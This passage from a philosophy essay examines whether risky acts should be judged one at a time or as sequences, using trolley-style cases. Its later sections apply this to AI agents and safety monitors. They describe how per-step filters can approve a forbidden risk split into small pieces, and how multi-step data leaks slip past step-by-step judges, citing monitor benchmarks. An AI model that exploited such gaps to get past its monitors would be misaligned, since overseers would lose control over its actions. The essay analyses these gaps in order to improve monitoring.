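This gets closer to 20 as *n* grows, but never reaches it. So no number of rescues can justify a certain killing, which is what the absolutist wanted. Each pull carries a 2% risk, so it weighs 2.

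| Switches pulled | People saved | Value of saving them | Weight of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any switch that saves ten | 10 | 2.9 | 2 |
| Fourth or seventh | 50 | 9.1 | 2 |
| Fourth and seventh | 100 | 12.5 | 4 |
| All ten | 180 | 15 | 20 |

The plan to pull all ten switches fails, even though each pull passes by itself. As with Lee-Stronach's headache donor, what to do next depends on whether past benefits count. After pulls of the fourth and seventh switches, a third pull adds only about 0.4 if past benefits count, which is less than its weight of 2, and 2.9 if they don't. Lee-Stronach says in *Morality Under Risk* that the solution works only with a principled account of whether to evaluate single actions or sequences.

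An upper limit on benefits revives the old conflict because it brings back a risk threshold. Suppose a killing weighs 100 and benefits can approach but never reach 20. Then any act with at least a 20% chance of killing someone is wrong, whatever good it does. Below 20%, a large enough benefit can justify the act. This is the threshold rule, with *t* equal to the limit on benefits divided by the weight of a killing.

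An absolutist could limit the value of a rescue only in outcomes where the agent has killed someone, which fits the idea that wrongdoing spoils the good it produces. But in every other outcome, the value of the rescue could still grow without limit. Even a 99% chance of killing someone would then be permissible if the act saved enough people, so the constraint would bind only an agent who was certain of breaking it.

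Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn (2024), in *Absolutism and its Limits*, agree that we can't treat lives as infinitely more important than minor ailments. They say that bounding the value of minor ailments looks more promising, but argue that it has its own problems. Bounding is even less attractive when the benefits are lives. In the model above, once the agent has saved a thousand people, saving another ten is worth less than a two-hundredth of what it was worth at the start. People still in danger could reasonably ask why their lives should count for less because others are safe.

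### Two tracks and three buttons

Acts and plans would also agree if we gave up constraints, so that killing someone counted no more heavily than failing to save them. In Huemer's terms, *W* would be 1. Kowalczyk defends a conclusion of this kind, permissivism, by arguing that constraints cause problems even for deontologists who refuse every compromise. Here he argues against ex-post deontology, which forbids pushing in Opaque Footbridge even though pushing would halve everyone's chance of death.

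The argument starts with a case called Two Opaque Tracks. The first track is the same as in Opaque Footbridge. A second track beside it has its own trolley, footbridge and three suitcases, which contain only sand. Button *a* moves A, unseen, to the matching suitcase at the second track, and buttons *b* and *c* do the same for B and C. Moving anyone also topples the suitcase on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley.

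A person at the first track dies unless they are on the footbridge, so their chance of death is two in three. A person at the second track dies only if they are on the footbridge, so their chance is one in three. Pressing all three buttons has the same result as pushing in Opaque Footbridge, and pressing none has the same result as not pushing.

| Buttons pressed | A's chance of death | B's | C's |
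|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *a* | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| *a* and *b* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Hare concludes that the agent should press each button, whatever they do about the others, and should therefore press all three. Kowalczyk thinks this conclusion is premature. Suppose pressing *a* would lead the agent to press *b* and *c*, while not pressing *a* would lead them to press neither. Choosing whether to press *a* then amounts to choosing whether to push in Opaque Footbridge, and an ex-post deontologist will refuse.

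Kowalczyk relies instead on One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto, the principle that if a choice affects only one person, the agent should do what gives that person the best prospect. Each row of the table is better than the one above it for exactly one person and makes no difference to anyone else. So in pairwise comparisons, pressing *a* beats pressing nothing, pressing *a* and *b* beats pressing only *a*, and pressing all three beats pressing *a* and *b*. But under ex-post deontology, pressing nothing is preferable to pressing all three, so the rankings form a cycle.

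A deontologist might tolerate the circle, since an agent who has all four options at once isn't choosing between pairs. The Timer Case presents the pairs one after another to prevent this reply.

### The Timer Case

A timer now controls who moves to the second track. The result depends on when the agent stops it:

| Timer stopped at | Who moves to the second track |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Nobody, and the survivor suffers mild trauma |
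| 12:30 | A, B and C |
| 13:00 | A and B |
| 13:30 | A |
| Never | Nobody |

At 13:30, stopping the timer helps A and affects nobody else, so the agent should stop it. At 13:00, an agent who foresees this is choosing between moving A and B now and moving A alone later. Only B's prospects depend on this choice, so the agent should stop the timer then. By the same reasoning, the agent should stop the timer at 12:30 for C's sake.

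At 12:00 the agent can therefore expect that waiting will lead to all three moving, which is equivalent to pushing in Opaque Footbridge. Ex-post deontology requires the agent to stop the timer immediately. Two people then die at the first track and the third is traumatised. If the agent had let the timer run out, the same two would have died and the third would have been fine. This violates Sequential Pareto, since stopping the timer leaves one person worse off and nobody better off.

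Looking ahead doesn't help, because it causes this difficulty. A resolute agent could decide at 12:00 never to stop the timer, and stick to that decision. They would need to break One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto only once, at 13:30, by refusing to halve A's chance of death.

### Which premise could a deontologist reject?

Kowalczyk thinks that refusing to help A at 13:30 would be "causal fetishism", because the agent would care more about how a death comes about than about the only person affected. An agent who refuses to kill A in Transparent Footbridge can at least claim to be acting for A's sake, but an agent who refuses to help A here can't. A surgeon would make much the same mistake by refusing to perform an operation that would halve an unconscious patient's chance of death, on the grounds that the operation itself might kill the patient.

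A more promising reply is that pressing *b* affects more than B. If A is alone at the second track and falls from the footbridge, the fall saves only sand. Once B is there, A's fall can save B, so the agent may be using A for someone else's benefit. A deontologist could say this matters to how the agent treats A, even if it doesn't change A's prospects. But A would have fallen anyway, and letting someone else benefit from such a death doesn't usually wrong the person who dies.

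Kowalczyk also assumes that an agent who has acted permissibly so far expects to go on doing so. The assumption seems hard to reject, and it is weaker than what backward induction often requires, since the agent never has to predict what they would do after breaking their own rules.

The verdict at 12:00 is easier to question, because waiting then doesn't kill anyone. If a constraint applies only to what the agent is doing now, as Tarsney thinks, it doesn't forbid waiting, even when the agent expects to stop the timer half an hour later. At 12:30 only C's prospects are at stake, so stopping the timer is permissible then. An agent who waits and then stops the timer avoids the pointless trauma, but reaches the result of the forbidden push by two permissible steps. They escape Kowalczyk's argument by accepting the conflict in Ten Switches.

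Deontologists could instead stop trying to act in everyone's interest under uncertainty, and permit killing only when everyone can see that it is best for all, including the victim. Kowalczyk's Shuffle Case is meant to challenge this position. A, B and C take turns on the footbridge in full view, and then A returns to it. During each turn, the agent can first choose to leave, which stops the shuffle and lets the two people on the track die. If the agent stays, half an hour later they can topple whoever is on the footbridge.

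Suppose it is C's turn and the chance to leave has passed. If the agent waits, A will return to the footbridge and B and C will die. Toppling C saves B and leaves C no worse off, so the agent should do it. But an agent who foresaw this half an hour earlier had to leave then, to avoid killing C for the sake of A and B. The same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so the agent has to leave at the start, which traumatises A for nothing. A deontologist can avoid this by refusing to kill even people who would otherwise die, but that means letting B die at the last step, when killing C would make C no worse off.

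### Finite weights and the victim's own interest

Kowalczyk's cases are also a problem for Huemer's proposal, although a theory that adds up finite weights can't rank options in a cycle. Pressing button *a* has a one in three chance of killing A, which, if *W* is 200, counts against pressing it as much as the loss of about 67 lives would. Pressing it also removes a two in three chance that the first trolley kills A, but this benefit is worth only two-thirds of a life. The proposal therefore implies that the agent shouldn't press *a*, even though doing so would halve A's chance of death and affect nobody else.

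An ordinary medical case has the same structure. Ten patients are unconscious, and nine of them have a fatal disease, but nobody can tell which nine. A drug would cure those nine but kill the healthy one, so giving it to everyone cuts each patient's chance of death from 90% to 10%. It seems clear that the doctor should do this. But giving everyone the drug is certain to kill one patient, which weighs 200, and it saves only nine.

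The obvious repair is to drop the extra weight when a risk is in the interest of the person who bears it. In the drug case, this amounts to ex-ante deontology, and an agent may again have a reason to act before learning who will die. A narrower repair would drop the weight only when nobody else is affected. The agent could then press each button for one person's sake but not all three for everyone's sake, and the circle of verdicts would return. So Huemer's proposal makes acts and plans agree only if killing someone carries the same weight no matter who stands to gain from the risk.

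Permissivism has none of these problems. It implies that the doctor should give the drug and the agent should press all three buttons, and Kowalczyk argues that it takes individual people more seriously than deontology does. But it also implies that the agent should kill A in Transparent Footbridge. And it provides no constraint to protect the healthy patient in Transplant, so the surgeon would need some other reason not to operate.

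## What happens when an AI agent checks its actions one at a time?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through many actions, such as reading files, running code and sending messages. If a filter checks these actions one at a time, the agent can be in the same position as a person facing ten switches. A filter that approved any action with a risk below 5% would approve all ten pulls. Engineers and mathematicians worked on a version of this problem well before today's AI agents existed.

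### Limits on actions and limits on whole runs

A Markov decision process is a standard model of a machine that makes one choice after another. It lists the states the machine can be in, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Actions also earn rewards, and the planner looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

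A constrained Markov decision process adds a second score, usually called a cost, and a limit on its expected total. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* covers the general theory. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives the example of a planetary rover that should drive as little as possible while keeping the chance of a failed mission below a chosen limit.

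In Ten Switches, the state is the switch the agent has reached, the reward is the number of people saved, and the constraint is on the risk of killing someone. A limit on each action permits every pull, but a planner that applies the 5% limit to the whole run chooses only the fourth and seventh switches. If the planner plans again at the fifth switch with a new 5% limit, it adds two more pulls, as the myopic agent did.

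### An optimal policy that stops being optimal

Planners usually rely on Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, a policy that is best from the start should also be best from any state the machine reaches by following it. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) discusses a counterexample that Moshe Haviv published in 1996.

A machine has a 50% chance of entering a routine that earns nothing and puts it in a bad state 20% of the time. Otherwise, it chooses between a safer routine that earns $10 a step and a riskier one that earns $20 a step but puts it in a bad state 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

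At the start, a plan to take the $20 routine means the machine can expect to spend 15% of its time in bad states, the average of 20% and 10%. This is over the 12.5% limit, so the machine has to plan on the $10 routine. But if it avoids the first routine and reaches the choice, taking the $20 routine would mean spending only 10% of its time in bad states. A planner who applied the limit afresh at that point would switch to the $20 routine.

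Chong and colleagues preserve a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit along the way. Because the chance of entering the first routine has used up part of the original allowance, the machine may spend at most 5% of its time in bad states from the choice onwards (20% and 5% average to 12.5%). Under this tighter limit, the $10 routine is still the best choice.

### Carrying the allowance forward

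Chow and Pavone's method makes the remaining risk allowance part of the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action and sets an allowance for every state that might come next. The cost of the current step plus the risk allowed for later must not exceed the current allowance. The planner works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each combination of state and allowance.

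We can do the same for Ten Switches. If the remaining allowance is *a* and a pull has risk *p*, the agent may pull only if *p* is no greater than *a*. The allowance then falls to:

(*a* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

This is the running total from earlier, counted down from 5% instead of up from zero. Let *V*(*k*, *a*) be the largest number of people the agent can save from switch *k* onwards with allowance *a*, and let *b* be the number that switch *k* saves. When the agent may pull, *V*(*k*, *a*) is the larger of these two numbers:

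- **Leave the switch:** *V*(*k* + 1, *a*)
- **Pull the switch:** *b* + *V*(*k* + 1, (*a* − *p*) / (1 − *p*))

After the tenth switch, *V* is 0. Working back from there gives these choices:

| Switch | Allowance left | People saved from here on if the agent pulls | If it leaves the switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 5% | 60 | 100 | Leave |
| 4 | 5% | 100 | 60 | Pull |
| 5 and 6 | 3.06% | 10 | 50 | Leave |
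| 7 | 3.06% | 50 | 10 | Pull |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 1.08% | Not permitted | 0 | Leave |

At the first switch, pulling saves ten people but leaves room for only one of the two large rescues. The agent therefore waits, even though it decides about each switch only when it reaches it. The sophisticated agent described earlier pulled the last two switches because it expected to have a fresh 5% when it got there, whereas this agent knows it will have less.

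Chow and Pavone point out that if we treat the allowance as part of the state, the best action depends only on the present state. But the allowance is a record of past risks, so the method still violates separability. Two machines at the eighth switch, with the same people in danger, will act differently if only one of them has already made two pulls. The method is in effect Machina's form of resolute choice, with the allowance stored as a number in the machine's memory.

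### Risks that came to nothing

In Haviv's example, the machine gives up $10 a step because of a routine it can no longer enter. Chong and colleagues think this is a legitimate worry, and add an example in which past luck loosens the limit instead. Someone with a 1% chance of winning the lottery wants to keep their chance of going broke before retirement below 30%. If they don't win and live modestly, the chance is 20%. Planning to squander the prize if they win would raise their overall chance of going broke to only 20.8%, even if squandering it were certain to ruin them. The limit therefore allows them to squander it, simply because they were unlikely to win.

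The warning light on the fourth switch creates a similar problem. The light has only a one in ten chance of being red, so a planner can allow a 21.6% risk on red and 2% on green, for an average of 3.96%. The agent may then pull the fourth switch on red, at a 20% risk, and still pull the seventh.

Haviv preferred to require the limit to hold on every possible run. This would stop the lottery winner, but no policy could satisfy it in Haviv's own example, because the machine can't avoid the chance of entering the first routine. Chong and colleagues suggest limiting only what a decision can still affect, which would let the machine take the $20. But at the third switch, the agent can no longer affect the risks from the first two pulls, so this limit would start again at 5%, just as it does when the agent checks each action separately.

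A whole-run limit can also measure the wrong thing. In *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015), Chow and Pavone consider a limit on the variance of the total cost, or how widely it varies. One policy costs either 10 or 20, with equal probability, while another always costs 20. If the variance must stay below 25, the planner has to choose the second policy. A machine that by luck avoids a cost of 10 at the first step must then choose to incur 20 at the next, instead of 10, to keep the total at 20.

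### What the method needs

The remaining-allowance method works only if the planner knows the probabilities. A planner who believed each pull had a 2% risk would allow two pulls, but if the true risk were 3%, the two together would carry 5.91% and exceed the 5% limit. A 5% limit on each action would be less sensitive to this mistake, since 3% is still below it. AI agents may also fail to use what they know about risk. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that language models often call an action dangerous when asked about it, but miss the same danger during a task or perform the action themselves.

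The planner also needs to know where a run starts and ends. An agent that doesn't know the seventh switch is coming has no reason to save any of its allowance for it. Deciding where one series ends and the next begins is already hard for human agents. It is a practical problem for software because an operator can restart the same program repeatedly, with a fresh allowance each time.

Finally, the check needs a record of the risks already taken. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study cases in which an action's compliance with company policy depends on facts the agent can't see, including what happened earlier in the session. They tested five models and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. Their solution keeps the relevant information outside the agent, where a separate program simulates each proposed action on a map of the organisation's data, then allows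 it, blocks it or asks for clarification. The program reached 93.0% accuracy, although some kinds of violation remained difficult.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a shared risk budget for the whole run. The system uses fixed rules and a language model to score how dangerous each step is, and subtracts the score from the budget. Before approving an action, it samples several possible results and focuses on the worst ones. If the estimated danger of those results exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and tries another. After repeated failures, it ends the run.

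This resembles the running total we considered for human agents and has the same weakness. It checks only whether the next step fits within the budget, not whether saving the budget for a later step would be better. The scores also aren't probabilities, so staying within the budget doesn't guarantee that the chance of harm is below any particular level.

### Absolute constraints for AI systems

A planner can enforce a risk limit without any view about why killing is wrong. In *Absolutist AI* (2023), Barrington argues for training AI systems to treat some acts as forbidden whatever good they would do. The argument is mainly about safety and doesn't assume that absolutism is true. If an AI system sets out to kill millions of people, its goals are much more likely to be flawed than the killing is to be justified. A constraint would also stop a system from replacing humanity with a larger and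 happier population. Other constraints could forbid it from interfering with attempts to shut it down, or from trying out catastrophic acts to learn from them.

Barrington proposes that the system calculate the expected seriousness of an act's violations, round it to the nearest multiple of some unit, and prefer the act with the lowest result. If two acts tie, the system chooses the one with the better expected consequences. Driving to the supermarket is so unlikely to kill anyone that its expected seriousness rounds to zero. Unlike a rule that ignores small probabilities, this one also depends on how many people might die. A one in a thousand chance of killing a billion people will not round to zero, even if the same chance of killing one person does.

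Suppose the rule rounds expected killings to the nearest tenth. In Ten Switches, one pull has an expected 0.02 killings and two pulls have 0.04, both of which round to zero. Three pulls have an expected 0.06, which rounds to 0.1, so no number of rescues can justify them while leaving the switches alone is an option. The rule therefore permits each pull on its own but forbids the series, as a 5% threshold does.

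Barrington recognises that an agent could divide a forbidden risk into permitted pieces, and suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk. In Ten Switches, the rounding unit could shrink to 0.06 after the first pull and 0.02 after the second, which makes it a form of remaining allowance. A third pull would then round to 0.02 instead of zero, and the agent would have to stop.

Memory would matter in training too. Barrington suggests training a system in two parts: a maximiser that proposes whatever would earn the most reward, and a vetoer that refuses any act with too high a risk. A maximiser rewarded for each life saved would propose all ten pulls, and a vetoer with a fixed 5% limit would approve them one by one. It could stop the third pull only if it kept track of what it had already approved.

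Some constraints of this kind are already in use. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Claude is mostly meant to weigh many considerations together, but it also has hard constraints, which are things it should never do. This combination resembles the threshold rule.

A developer who writes a prohibition like this has to decide how likely a violation must be before the prohibition applies. It is rarely certain how someone will use a model's help, so the any-risk rule and the certainty rule would work no better here than they do for people. A word such as "likely" is more natural than a percentage, but it still sets a threshold. Suppose a model had to refuse any step that was more likely than not to cause a violation. It could still take two independent steps that each had a 30% chance of causing one, even though the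 chance of at least one violation would be 51%.

### Checking steps and checking runs

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested whether checking single steps misses violations. In their opening example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Each step looks ordinary, but together they leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori gave an agent based on Claude Sonnet 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment and recorded 357 runs. They compared several monitors on 72 of these runs, 38 of which contained a violation.

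One monitor was a language model that judged each step on its own. Another version also received the three most recent actions. A third monitor kept a record of the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. It used this record to estimate the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

| Monitor | Violating runs caught, out of 38 | Safe runs wrongly flagged, out of 34 |
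|---|---|---|
| Judge without memory | 20 | 13 |
| Judge with the three most recent actions | 22 | 16 |
| Monitor with a running record | 36 | 4 |

The comparison favours the running record, because Dhodapkar and Pishori used the same categories and rules to decide which runs contained violations. The rules also couldn't detect whether an agent had removed private details before sending an email. The third monitor also had access to the type of task, which was nearly enough on its own to identify the violations. Of the 200 runs that involved communication or data handling, 180 contained a violation, but only 6 of the other 157 did. Flagging every run of those two types would have caught 97% of the violations in the full set and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

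Leaking data in this way also differs from Ten Switches. Whether an email is safe to send depends on what the agent has read, much as the second cut in Bomb Squad depends on the first. A judge who knew about the confidential file could object to the email as a single act. In Ten Switches, the third pull has a 2% risk whether or not the agent remembers the first two.

Checking each step of a run can work better than judging only its outcome. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested a language model as a judge on 400 runs of a simulated support desk, some with a fault inserted at one step. Four kinds of fault didn't change the final reply. Given only the request and the reply, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault of those four kinds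 and flagged none of 100 correct runs. Each faulty run had gone wrong at a single step, so act-by-act evaluation should do well on them.

Some ways of scoring a run would miss the problem in Ten Switches. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a run as unsafe if at least one action in it violates a safety criterion. If that criterion were a 5% limit on the risk of each action, a run in which the agent pulled all ten switches would count as safe.

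*PASTABench* (2026), a set of test cases for AI agents, responds to complaints that step-by-step checks overlook accumulating risk and that verdicts on whole runs usually come too late to prevent harm. It marks the first sign of danger in each run and the later point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In Ten Switches, both marks are hard to place for the same reason that it was hard to say which pull was wrong.
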